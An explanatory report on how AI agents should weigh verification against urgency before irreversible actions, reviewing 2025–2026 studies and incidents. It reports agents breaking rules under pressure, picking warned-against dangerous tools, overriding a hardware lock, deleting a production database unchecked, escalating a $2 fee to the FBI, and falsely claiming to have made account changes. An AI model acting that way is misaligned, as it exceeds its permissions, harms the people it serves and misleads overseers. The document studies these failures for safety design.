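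The algorithm's main advantage over a confidence threshold is that it takes the stakes into account. After nine questions in one diagnosis, the model was 90% confident that the patient had irritable bowel syndrome. An agent with a 90% threshold would have stopped there and been wrong. The algorithm estimated the value of another question at 0.70, well above the 0.05 penalty for asking it, and reached the right answer, constipation, after 13 questions. In an animal game, it stopped after eight questions with only 55% confidence because a wrong guess would lose little. The threshold agent asked 17 questions and gave the same correct answer.

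### Checks that could change the action

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that a check never gets a positive score if it is scored by how much it is expected to reduce the risk of the agent's planned action.

Suppose *p* is 50% and the agent plans to erase the server. Its expected loss from a needless erasure is 0.5 × 40 = 20. A perfect check is equally likely to show that the claim is true, which lowers the expected loss to 0, or false, which raises it to 40. The average is still 20, so the check scores 0, minus any loss the check itself causes, and an agent that used this score would never check anything.

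The general proof works the same way. Under Bayes' rule, the beliefs an agent might hold after a check average out to the belief it holds now, so checking doesn't change the average risk of a fixed action. The check in the earlier calculation is worth 20 only because the agent can leave the server alone if the claim turns out to be false.

Wang and colleagues study agents that act on what they remember from earlier sessions. For example, an agent might have a delivery address that the user gave it sixty days ago. It can send routine documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable, and refuse to send it if it can't confirm. The memory is the same in both cases, so the agent can't decide whether to check from a reliability score alone.

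They prove that, under some conditions, as a mistake becomes more harmful, the best choice changes from acting to checking first, and then to declining without a check. The plant example follows this pattern when *p* is 5% and reading the sensors is free. If a needless erasure would lose less than about 0.55 units, the agent should erase the server whatever the sensors show. If it would lose between 0.55 and 95 units, the agent should read the sensors first. Above 95, the agent should decline without reading them, because even a confirmation wouldn't justify the erasure.

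The program AMV-Guard lists the facts that an action depends on, estimates how likely each is to be wrong, and chooses which to check. Its tests used simulated tools for messages, contacts and device settings.

| Policy | Cases in which a harmful action went ahead | Average cost of checks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 66.7% | 0 | 68.2% |
| Check everything available | 23.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% |
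| Choose the checks in advance | 0% | 1.84 | 72.3% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 73.9% |

Checking everything still let many harmful actions through, because that policy didn't account for the risk left by unreliable checks. AMV-Guard's 0% excludes cases in which the agent proposed the wrong action from the start. Counting those, 7% of all runs ended in harm. In a second simulated environment, AMV-Guard let harmful actions through in 7.9% of cases. It also completed slightly fewer tasks there than the policy that chose its checks in advance, but used fewer resources on checks.

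#### Do models ask about the facts that matter?

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built a benchmark called Ask2Decide that can answer this exactly. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning staff. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, and an operator knows the missing facts. For each hidden fact *h*, a solver calculates

regret of *h* = min over plans of max(loss if *h* is false, loss if *h* is true)

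The regret is the loss that the safest plan could still incur if the agent doesn't know whether *h* is true. If one plan is best either way, the regret is 0 and asking about *h* can't improve the decision. The regret is calculated without probabilities, so it measures how much *h* could matter, not how much the agent should expect to gain by asking.

In one task, a sweet maker must choose a blend of ingredients. Replacing the assumed price of glucose syrup with the true price lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the same blend is best at both prices, so the regret from not asking is 0. The true price of maltose changes which blend is best, so the agent should ask about it.

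The benchmark pairs facts that change the best plan with similar facts that don't. For example, one vehicle's early return changes the best route, while another's doesn't. The four language models tested uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32–41% of the similar facts that didn't. Their first plans were impossible to carry out in 58–98% of tasks, compared with 5–28% when they received all the facts at the start.

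The operator answers only questions about particular objects, so an agent can't ask "any other constraints?" as it could with a helpful supervisor. Even so, the models were only slightly better at finding the facts that mattered than the ones that didn't. They often repaired plans that the operator rejected, but revising a plan doesn't restore a server that an agent has already erased.

### Asking first or being corrected afterwards

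Sometimes the agent can act on its best guess and let the user correct it. Suppose a request has two equally likely meanings, a right answer is worth 1, and each question or correction costs 0.1. The agent's choices are then worth:

- 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 if it asks first
- 0.5 if it answers at once and the user can't correct it
- 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.95 if it answers at once and the user can correct it

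The third choice is best because the user has to say something only when the guess is wrong.

REVOIR, an algorithm described in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), compares the value of asking with the value of acting, and counts a likely correction by the user as part of the value of acting. On ambiguous factual questions, with a small Llama model, it needed up to 5.6 clarifying questions to do its best when its first answer was final. When users could correct it, its answers were slightly better after a total of two to four questions and corrections. The other methods asked more questions when corrections were possible, although questions were less necessary then.

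In a simulated kitchen, REVOIR satisfied 56% of new users' hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

At the plant, the supervisor could correct a needless disconnection but not a needless erasure, so REVOIR's reason for acting first doesn't apply to erasing the server.

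### Asking early or late in a long task

An agent can also use up the value of an answer through its own work. If it spends an hour building a report for the wrong quarter, learning the right one no longer helps as much. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper bound:

value of an answer at time *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − share of the work so far that depended on it)

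The last factor is similar to the surviving share, *s*.

To measure the effect, the researchers removed a piece of information from each of 84 task descriptions and gave it to the agent at a chosen point. They recorded how often at least one of three attempts succeeded. The table shows results from two of their three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests software tool use, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests code repair.

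| Missing information | Never given | After 10% of the task | After 50% | After 90% | Given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (tools) | 40% | 78% | 44% | 39% | 80% |
| Data source (tools) | 33% | 46% | 36% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal (code) | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Rule or limit (code) | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

With the software tools, learning the goal helped a great deal at the start but hardly at all by the middle. In code repair, learning it late still helped. Gulati and colleagues state in their abstract that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but the last two rows contradict this. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little. On the third benchmark, simulated office work, timing had little visible effect, partly because the agents usually failed even with complete instructions.

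Three models also decided for themselves when to ask, in 100 office sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. None usually asked early enough to learn the goal before doing much of the work.

### When the person is busy or away

So far, the main drawback of asking has been the user's effort in answering. But one person may supervise several agents, and one agent's question can delay the answer to another's. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models a person who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Meanwhile, each agent can wait, do other work, or search its records for the answer and withdraw its question if the search succeeds.

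Searching becomes less promising with each failure, because the answer may not be in the records. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the records contain the answer, and that each search finds it half the time if they do. The first search has a 40% chance of success. That chance falls to 33% after one failure, 25% after two and 17% after three, so at some point the agent should ask instead of searching again.

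An agent that still has other work to do may be better off asking sooner, because the person can answer while it works. When several agents have questions waiting, the best order for answering them depends on all the questions, so the agents can't find it by each ranking its own. Wang, Liu and Wang estimate how much the two tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, their method did 0.07% worse than the best possible plan on average, and 18–31% better than three common rules for when to ask.

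Suppose the plant's supervisor has a one in five chance of being available each minute, and the benefit of erasing the server falls by 3 units a minute if the claim is true. Waiting for her answer then takes five minutes on average and reduces that benefit by 15 units. If she has to answer a routine question first, the average wait is ten minutes and the loss is about 30 units. Assuming her answers are always right, the longer wait lowers how likely the claim must be to justify erasing the server at once, from 73% to 57%. The system should put the urgent question first, but an attacker could exploit that by calling every message urgent.

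The model assumes that the person's answers are correct and that the agents know how often she is available and how likely a search is to succeed. It also assumes a steady penalty for delay, so it doesn't cover cases such as a valve that opens at a fixed time.

### Are the probabilities good enough?

All the methods that start from a model's beliefs need those beliefs to be reasonably well calibrated, meaning that claims it considers 80% likely are true about 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues tested AMV-Guard with and without calibration. When it used the language model's stated confidence directly, the average calibration error was 32 percentage points, and AMV-Guard made no checks and let a harmful action through in 66% of cases. After the researchers corrected the probabilities using past cases with known outcomes, the error fell to 8 points and no harmful actions went through.

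That correction needs suitable past cases. At the plant, where a warning arrives on about 1% of nights and 5% of warnings are true, ten years would produce about 36 warnings, one or two of them true. That is far too few to tell whether 5% is the right figure. Simulated attacks could provide more useful data, but only if they resemble real ones.

Dong and colleagues found that their models were reasonably calibrated about animals and less so about diseases. They compared only the most likely answer with the truth, so this didn't test the other probabilities the algorithm uses.

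The model can also break Bayes' rule when it produces new probabilities in step 5 of the algorithm. Suppose *p* is 5% and the agent considers a question with two equally likely answers that tell it nothing about the intruder. If the model would wrongly raise *p* to 35% after one answer and leave it at 5% after the other, the algorithm would value the useless question at 4.5. A designer can look for this mistake by testing whether the updated probabilities average out to the original one. In this example, they average 20% instead of 5%.

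Giving a model more time to think may not lead it to ask more questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at any reasoning setting above "low". They suggest that it spent the extra effort on its answer rather than on considering whether it needed more information.

### Who decides what a mistake would cost?

The designer usually supplies the utilities. In the guessing games, the researchers made a diagnosis worth ten times as much as an animal. Wang and colleagues showed how much this choice can matter by giving AMV-Guard the same actions and evidence but changing the size of the possible loss. It checked 63% of cases when the loss was high and 16% when it was medium. A version that ignored the size of the loss let harmful actions through in 64% of high-loss cases, while the full version let none through.

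An operator who badly understated the damage from an erasure could therefore make a careful agent reckless.

### Checks that are useful only together

The basic algorithm evaluates one check at a time, so it can miss checks that help only in combination. At *p* = 5%, for instance, the less accurate sensor from the earlier example, which confirms 20% of false claims, is worth nothing by itself. But if two independent sensors of this kind both confirm the claim, *p* rises to 52%, so reading both is worth about 2.5. An agent that looks only one step ahead reads neither, because the first sensor has no value by itself.

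This happened often in the memory experiments, where an action may depend on several facts. In one configuration, AMV-Guard approved only 17% of safe actions when it looked one step ahead, and 100% when it could also consider pairs of checks. It approved no harmful actions in either case. Some facts in Ask2Decide behave similarly. For example, a 25-minute limit on passengers' journeys doesn't affect the best route by itself, but it does once the agent knows the other hidden facts.

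Looking further ahead wouldn't help an agent that lacks the right tools. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026), a position paper without experiments, points out that a value-of-information rule can only rank the checks available to the agent. It distinguishes obtaining new evidence, putting existing evidence into a clearer form, and testing a system to see how it responds. If the agent at the plant can only search the logs, it may correctly calculate that another search isn't worthwhile, even though it needs a camera pointed at the valve.

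### Evidence from emergencies

Very little of this research concerns emergencies. None of these experiments tests whether an agent checks a claim that people will be hurt unless it does something irreversible at once. The diagnosis game uses real conversations between doctors and patients, but the patients don't get worse while the agent asks questions. The memory experiments come closest, since some of their checks are unavailable, unreliable or contradictory, but nobody in them makes up a story to get the agent to act.

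Most of the users are also simulated. Tang and colleagues recorded 79 sessions with real people and found that after a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact needed to correct it. A standard simulated user left it out in only 7%. Suppose there is likewise a 43% chance that the agent learns nothing from calling the plant's supervisor. With *p* at 50% and 85% of the benefit surviving the call, calling her is then worth 33.9 instead of 42.5. That is only slightly better than the 30 from erasing the server at once.

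An agent in an emergency must also allow for the time the algorithm takes. With five possible checks and two possible results for each, it has to consider ten results to look one step ahead and up to 100 to look two steps ahead. If the language model considered them one at a time, at two seconds each, looking two steps ahead could take more than three minutes and lose about 10 units at the plant if the claim were true. The operator can avoid most of that delay by working out in advance which checks are worth making at which probabilities, so the agent only has to look up the answer when a warning arrives.

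## What do AI agents do under urgency and pressure?

An agent under pressure may hurry, break a rule or skip a check. Researchers need to measure these separately, because a hurried answer can still be right, and an agent can break a rule after checking everything it could. Most experiments so far have measured hurrying or rule-breaking, and few have given the agent a check it could skip.

### Telling an agent to hurry

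In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of AI agents, one as employer and one as candidate, negotiate a job offer. They had four, five or six minutes to agree on seven issues such as salary and holidays. Each message used up time as if spoken at 150 words a minute. The agents had no clock. In one version, they were told the time limit only at the start. In another, every message they received also stated how many seconds were left.

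The main tests used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Agents that knew only the time limit reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations, compared with 97 of 300 when they saw a countdown. Their first offers were worth about the same with or without the countdown, but they accepted offers much more readily with it. When the limit was a number of turns instead of minutes, at least 98% of negotiations ended in a deal, so the agents knew how to negotiate.

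The researchers then replaced the countdown with a fixed reminder that the deadline was approaching and that the agent should act with urgency. This reminder produced more deals than the countdown, even though it gave no information about the time left and used the same words at the first turn, with several minutes remaining, as at the last.

Sehgal and colleagues suggest that the model has trouble turning a number into a decision. An agent that reads "137 seconds left" has to work out that it has time for about 340 more words, or roughly four messages, and so should accept a decent offer soon. The reminder is a direct instruction to act quickly, so the agent can skip that reasoning. Follow-up tests in May 2026 make this explanation less certain. In one, the researchers told the agents to estimate the remaining time before each move. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in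 a deal.

| Model | Limit stated once | Told to estimate the time left | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

GPT-5.1 did better with its own estimates than with the exact figures, so the instruction to think about time may have helped it more than the figures did. GPT-5-mini gained nothing from the same instruction. The researchers observed only behaviour and say they can't explain why the models differ.

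This experiment measures haste in a setting where the agents were right to hurry. The deadline was real, they had nothing to check, and their main risk was losing a deal by being slow. The experiment doesn't show that an agent at the chemical plant would skip a sensor reading because someone told it to hurry. But the result is worrying, because a sentence with no information about the surviving share, *s*, changed behaviour more than an accurate measurement of the time left did, and anyone can add such a sentence to a false warning.

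The results also suggest that an operator should give its agent a clock. Without one, the agent can't easily tell when a check it expected to take five minutes has taken ten. Reasoning uses up time too. With its reasoning mode on, the small model Qwen3-8B generated about 2,500 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per message, and its negotiations ran out of time after about two messages. It made a deal in at most 3% of them, compared with over 31% when it didn't reason first.

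#### Does hurrying make an agent careless?

In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) gave six open models 2,017 questions, with and without a statement that the user was in a great hurry. The urgent wording shortened answers by an average of 11% on common-sense questions, 8% on school mathematics and 6% on difficult science questions. Accuracy hardly changed on the easier questions. On the science questions, all six models scored higher when hurried, by 0.2 to 4.1 percentage points.

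Urgent wording therefore doesn't always make a model less accurate. But these questions contained everything the model needed to answer them, while the agent at the plant has to find out whether the valve is about to open.

A second experiment comes closer to that problem. In a game called BombRush, an agent has 300 seconds to cross an 8-by-8 grid and reach a bomb, and time spent reasoning counts toward the limit. In the harder version, the bomb moves, and the agent must give up a move to find out where it is. Success rates ranged from 78% to 96% in the ordinary version and from 66% to 90% in the harder one, where most failures came from running out of time. A moving bomb is harder to reach anyway, so these figures don't show whether the agents checked its location too often or too rarely. An experiment that varied only how long each check takes could help answer that.

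An agent's remarks about urgency are a weak guide to how well it performs under time pressure. Wang and colleagues also counted how often the models mentioned time pressure in their reasoning. In the ordinary version, Llama-3.3-70B did so 64% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B less than 1% of the time, but their success rates were similar, at 89% and 85%.

### Breaking a rule to finish the task

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gives each agent two tools that would do the same job. One is safe but returns an error every time the agent calls it correctly. The other is dangerous, and the instructions explain the harm it would do. The agent can therefore finish its task only by using the tool it has been warned against. The researchers then put the agent under increasing pressure of one of six kinds, including time limits, shortages of resources and threats to the agent's own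 survival. The 979 scenarios involve cyberattacks, biological and chemical hazards, and AI systems that copy themselves without permission.

Every kind of pressure made agents more likely to choose the dangerous tool, and more intense pressure generally had a larger effect, though some models chose the tool sooner than others. Of the four models the paper highlights, OpenAI's o3 was the least likely to choose it and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most likely, with a score of 79% under pressure.

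Tool names also affected the score. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the dangerous tools had alarming names and 59.3% when they had harmless-sounding ones, although the descriptions and warnings stayed the same. One tool's name changed from a phrase about forcing "privilege escalation" to one about enabling direct access to logs. The agent at the plant might likewise be quicker to run a command called "reset controller" than one called "erase server", even if the manual made clear that both did the same thing.

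These scores measure rule-breaking. The agent already knows what the dangerous tool does, so it has no uncertain claim to check, and retrying the safe tool never works. A high score shows that an agent may break a rule when the permitted option fails, which matters if the plant's supervisor doesn't answer the phone. The scores don't measure how often an agent would ignore a working check.

#### Urgent words and shrinking options

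Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, distinguish the pressure of urgent wording, which a user can put into any message, from what they call agentic pressure, which builds up during a task as the agent runs out of permitted ways to finish it. In one of their examples, an agent has to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without booking a flight. It finds that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, tries several alternatives, and then books a flight "as an exception".

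The main experiment used 1,000 tasks in travel planning, web browsing, general tool use and medicine, with added rules that conflicted with the user's request. Sometimes no permitted plan existed. The table shows how well agents followed the rules and how often they succeeded under low and high pressure.

| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
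|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 55% | 61% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 47% | 66% | 59% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43% | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% | 33% | 12% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 32% | 13% | 9% |

Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents trade safety for success. This fits GPT-4o and, more weakly, Llama, both of which succeeded more often under high pressure. The other three models broke more rules without succeeding more often, so pressure seems to have worsened both their safety and their success. The success rates are hard to interpret, because a well-explained refusal counts as success when the task is impossible.

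Asking GPT-4o to look for violations in its own plan didn't help, and it still followed only 53% of the rules under high pressure. Splitting the work between two calls to the model was more successful. The first call reduced the user's messages and the error logs to a neutral summary, and the second made the plan from that summary alone. This raised the share of rules Gemini followed under high pressure from 47% to 56%, but GPT-4o's share only from 55% to 56%. A similar filter at the plant could remove the capital letters and pleading from a warning, but it would have to keep the claimed deadline, which the agent needs to estimate *s*.

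The main experiment can't separate the damage done by urgent language from that done by shrinking options, because the high-pressure tasks combined them. Other results suggest that each can matter. In a preliminary test without any urgent language, agents followed fewer rules when tasks ran to more than fifty steps or when tools failed at random. In the Tokyo example, which is only one pair of transcripts, an agent that found the same late trains but received no urgent messages refused to book the flight.

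Two medical examples are harder to interpret. In one, an agent declines to prescribe antibiotics for a child with a fever and a sore throat. In the other, a patient is deteriorating with no help nearby, and the agent overrides a hardware lock, arguing that saving a life matters more than the security rule. Jiang and Tang treat the override as a failure caused by pressure. But the second patient has far more to lose and less time, so an expected-value calculation could also favour a different choice. Researchers can count how often agents break a rule without learning whether they judged the emergency correctly.

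### Acting without verification

*Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026), a study of customer-support agents, comes closest to measuring whether agents skip checks. A simulated customer asked seven models to change the email address on an account. The agent's policy allowed the change only if the system reported that the customer had entered a valid identity code. In some conversations the code was valid, in some it was invalid, and in others nobody had tried to verify the customer. The customer then kept pressing by claiming expertise, saying that other people agreed, citing a source or repeating the demand.

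| Model | Acted with no verification | Acted after an invalid code | Refused after a valid code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 2.5% | 0% | 50.4% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 12.9% | 3.1% | 2.9% |

The smallest model was four times as likely to act when nobody had checked the customer's identity as when a check had failed. Claimed expertise caused most of its violations. In scenarios it had handled correctly without pressure, it gave way in 36% of the unverified conversations that used this tactic and in at most 5% of those that used any other. Repeating the demand never worked on any model in those scenarios.

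Ministral 3 8B refused half of the customers who had entered a valid code, and told another 20% that it had changed the address when it hadn't. Counting only unauthorised changes would miss these failures and make the model look fairly safe. At the plant, an agent that falsely reported disconnecting the server could do serious harm, because the supervisor would think she had more time than she did.

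The same models also answered exam questions while a user disputed their answers. Llama 3.3 70B gave up correct answers in at least 96% of these conversations, yet it never changed an account without verification. So a model that gives in easily during an argument may still follow an explicit rule about an action. More forceful wording from the user made little difference to most of the models, but the two GPT-6 models conceded less often when the wording was more forceful.

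This experiment measures whether an agent acts without a required check, but the system checked automatically and instantly, so the agent never had to decide whether a check was worth the wait. None of the customers said time was short, and a mistaken refusal caused only inconvenience. The zeros in the table are encouraging for ordinary account changes, but they don't show what the same models would do if a check took five minutes during a gas leak.

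#### Telling agents to be more sceptical

Basta and colleagues also tested an instruction to re-check an answer when a user insists or claims expertise, and to change it only if an argument or fact holds up. When users claimed expertise, the instruction reduced how often Llama conceded from 97% to 11% if the user was wrong, and from 99% to 38% if the user was right.

Suppose the agent at the plant responded to false and true warnings in these proportions and erased the server whenever it gave in. If 5% of warnings were true, the sceptical instruction would cut its expected loss from about 32 to about 2, though ignoring every warning would be better still. If 50% were true, the instruction would lower the expected value from about 30 to 17. It helps only if fewer than about 36% of warnings are true. An agent that can read the sensors would do better to check them than to be more suspicious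 of every warning.

### What would a test of emergencies need?

None of these experiments varies stakes, delay and reversibility independently. An experiment that did could show whether an agent responds to the right factors, because the odds rule predicts how each should affect its choice. The table shows how likely a claim must be to justify acting without a perfect check. The last column represents a plant with a good backup.

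| Benefit if the claim is true | Share lost by checking | Needless erasure loses 40 | Needless erasure loses 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | None | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | None | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 89% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 44% | 9% |
| 100 | 50% | 44% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 7% | 1% |

The first two rows are the simplest test because the agent loses nothing by checking. If it skipped more checks when the danger was ten times greater, it would be reacting to how frightening the claim was rather than to what it would lose by waiting. The third and fourth rows test for the opposite mistake. There the agent does lose something by checking, so it would wait too long if it ignored the size of the danger.

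The researchers would also have to include both true and false warnings, so that an agent couldn't get a perfect score by always acting or always refusing. The damage would still be simulated, which is a weakness. Jiang and Tang acknowledge that the stakes in their own tests were hypothetical, and they think real pressure would make agents behave worse. It might, but an agent might also take more care if it believed the damage would be real.

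### A deleted database

In April 2026, an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete PocketOS's production database, which held the live records the company ran on. The agent could have checked first. Most of the details come from the company's founder, so they are one side's account.

Checking first would probably have lost very little, even if the deletion was justified, because leaving a database undeleted for another minute rarely does any harm. The deletion was hard to reverse without a backup, so before acting, the agent needed to know exactly what its command would delete and whether there was a recent backup that the command couldn't reach.

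To see how much a check is worth in a case like this, suppose, with invented numbers, that deleting the right data gains 1 unit and deleting the wrong data loses 1,000. If the agent is 99% sure that it has the right data, deleting at once has an expected value of about −9. A perfect check that reduces the benefit of a correct deletion by 1% raises this to almost +1. By the odds rule, the agent should skip that check only if the odds that it has the right data are better than 100,000 to 1, and a language model's confidence can't support odds like that.

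At that speed, someone watching would also have had almost no time to step in, so any approval or waiting period has to come before the command runs. The incident shows that an agent can skip an available check, but it doesn't show whether urgency was the reason or how often agents make this mistake.

### A $2 fee

An agent in a vending-machine trial published in 2025 tried to report a $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. The agent had very little to lose by waiting. Even if the fee had been fraudulent and charged every day, taking a day to ask about it would have cost the business another $2, which it might have recovered later.

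A report to the police, like any message to outsiders, is hard to take back. A false one would probably do only modest damage, but even that could far exceed the fee. If a false report wasted $100 worth of other people's time and a justified one recovered the $2, the agent would have needed to be about 98% sure (100/102) to break even, even with no way to check. But it could probably have settled the matter by asking whoever ran the machine, so checking was worth far more than the delay would have lost.

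The agent itself decided that a small charge was a crime, so distrusting warnings from strangers wouldn't prevent a mistake like this. Requiring the agent to ask its operator before contacting outside authorities about money would have stopped the report. The charge was $2 a day, so waiting a week for the operator's answer would have cost only $14.

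## What would a genuine exception look like?

Some emergencies leave no time to check. If someone collapses and stops breathing normally, a bystander shouldn't wait for a diagnosis before trying to help. The odds rule can show how that case differs from the message at the plant.

### The conditions

Written as a product, the odds rule for acting at once instead of making a perfect check is

odds that the claim is true × B × (1 − *s*) > C

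An agent therefore has the strongest case for acting at once when:

- it has strong evidence for the claim that doesn't come from the person making it
- most of the benefit would disappear before any check could finish
- no holding action would preserve enough of that benefit
- no authorised person can answer in time
- the step would probably work
- a false alarm would do little damage

A genuine exception strictly requires only two things. Waiting must lose something even if the agent makes the best use of its checks, holds and phone calls, because otherwise the left side is zero. The step must also do more good than harm when the claim is true.

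The other conditions are matters of degree, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. If acting on a false alarm would do a tenth as much damage, the agent can act when the odds that the claim is true are a tenth as high. Holds and supervisors matter because they reduce what the agent loses by waiting. If the supervisor doesn't answer, the agent has one fewer way to check, but the claim is no more likely to be true.

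Suppose erasing the server stops a real intruder only half the time, instead of always, as we have assumed so far. Erasing still does 40 units of damage, so acting in time on a true claim is worth 0.5 × 140 − 40 = 30 instead of 100. The probability needed to justify acting at once rises from 73% to 84%. If erasing works less than about 29% of the time, the agent shouldn't do it even when an intruder is certainly there.

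The agent also needs independent evidence for the other numbers in the rule, because the sender can invent the deadline and the size of the danger as easily as they can invent the intruder.

It is also hard for an agent to have strong evidence when it has no time to collect any. Usually, it must have collected the evidence while monitoring the situation before the emergency began.

### Why most exceptions are cheap

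The table shows the probability above which acting at once beats a perfect check, with B fixed at 100.

| Damage from a false alarm | 85% of the benefit survives a check | 50% survives | 10% survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 73% | 44% | 31% |
| 10 | 40% | 17% | 10% |
| 1 | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The threshold in the top row can't fall below 29%, even if checking would lose the whole benefit, so a tight deadline can't justify erasing the server on a claim that is 5% likely to be true. But if a false alarm does 1 unit of harm instead of 40, acting at once is right above about 6%, or above about 1% if only a tenth of the benefit would also survive a check. Urgent claims from strangers will reach those lower thresholds far more often than they reach 73%, so most genuine exceptions will involve actions that do little harm if the claim is false.

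These figures hold only if the less disruptive step prevents as much harm as the drastic one would, and many such steps prevent less. Disconnecting the plant's server preserves only 13 units during the check, so it is worthwhile only if the claim is at least 8% likely. Calling the supervisor is even less disruptive. If a false alarm wastes 0.1 units of her time and calling later would lose 15 units, the agent should call at once if the claim is more than 0.7% likely.

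A cheap step also usually leaves the agent free to continue checking, and to stop if the claim turns out to be false.

### Cardiac arrest

In cardiac arrest, the heart suddenly stops pumping blood. A bystander can keep some blood moving with cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which is chest compressions, sometimes with rescue breaths. The American Heart Association's *Part 7* (2025) advises members of the public to assume cardiac arrest if an adult is unresponsive and isn't breathing normally. It doesn't ask them to check for a pulse, because people at every level of training find one hard to detect. Health professionals may check for up to ten seconds.

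CPR is urgent because its benefit disappears quickly. The American Heart Association's *Starting bystander CPR within 10 minutes of cardiac arrest may improve survival* (2024) describes a study of 198,869 witnessed arrests outside hospitals. People who received CPR within two minutes were 81% more likely to survive than those who received none from a bystander. The advantage was only 19% when CPR started up to ten minutes after the arrest, and there was none after that. About 23% (19/81) of the early advantage therefore remains at around ten minutes.

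Electric shocks for cardiac arrest are urgent too. Stieglis, Verkaik and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination*, studied 3,723 patients in the Netherlands with a chaotic heart rhythm that a shock can stop. Each extra minute between the emergency call and the first shock was associated with a 6% relative drop in the chance of survival. At that rate, a five-minute delay leaves about 73% of the original chance. Pagnoni, Bolognesi and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, describe an earlier study in Las Vegas casinos, where 74% of people survived if they received a shock within three minutes of collapsing and 49% if it came later.

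People often give CPR to someone who is not in cardiac arrest, but this seldom does much harm. In *Does delivering chest compressions to patients who are not in cardiac arrest*, Williamson, Heng and colleagues (2024) reviewed five studies covering 1,031 people who received compressions from members of the public but were not in cardiac arrest. Nine had injuries such as broken ribs or bleeding, and another 24 had symptoms such as chest pain. None of the studies attributed a death to the compressions. About one in five people who received CPR from the public were not in arrest when the ambulance crew assessed them, although the figure ranged from 3% to 40% between studies. Williamson and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low, partly because some of these people may have been in arrest when the compressions began.

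We can put rough numbers into the odds rule. Cho and Sohn (2026), in *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?*, estimate from 80,784 Korean cases that bystander CPR lets about 5.2 more people in every 100 survive with good brain function. Nine injuries among 1,031 people is about 0.9 per 100. If an injury is a tenth as bad as a death, C is 0.09. Suppose also that confirming the diagnosis first would lose a fifth of the benefit, or about 1.05. The bystander should then start compressions if the probability of cardiac arrest is above about 8%, and the actual probability is around 80%.

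These studies were observational, so patients who received quick help may have differed in other ways. Cho and Sohn also had to exclude many cases because nobody had recorded whether a bystander gave CPR. But the conclusion would hold even if the true benefit were a tenth as large, because the threshold would then be about 45%, still well below 80%.

Calling for help has even less downside, so it comes first. Resuscitation Council UK (2025) now advises people to call 999 for anyone who is unresponsive and to assess their breathing while waiting for an answer, so the caller acts and checks almost simultaneously. The trained call handler can then help the caller recognise cardiac arrest and can give instructions for CPR.

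The shock itself still requires a check, but the defibrillator does it automatically. It analyses the heart's rhythm and advises or delivers a shock only if the rhythm calls for one.

### A jet that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of a fighter jet that is about to hit the ground. This can happen when a pilot faints during a hard turn or loses track of which way is up. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, describes how it works on the F-16:

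1. The system predicts the jet's path from its position and altitude, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain.
2. If it predicts a crash, it prompts the pilot to act.
3. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the jet upright and starts a climb at 5 G, or five times the force of gravity.
4. Once the jet is on a safe path, it returns control to the pilot.

In one training flight, a student fainted in a turn of more than 8 G, and his jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet. He was less than four seconds from death when the jet recovered.

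The system starts the climb "at the last instant", according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which developed it with Lockheed Martin. As with any known deadline, waiting loses nothing while the jet still has room to climb, and it gives the pilot a chance to take over. The system calculates the deadline from its own measurements, so it doesn't rely on anyone's claim that time is running out.

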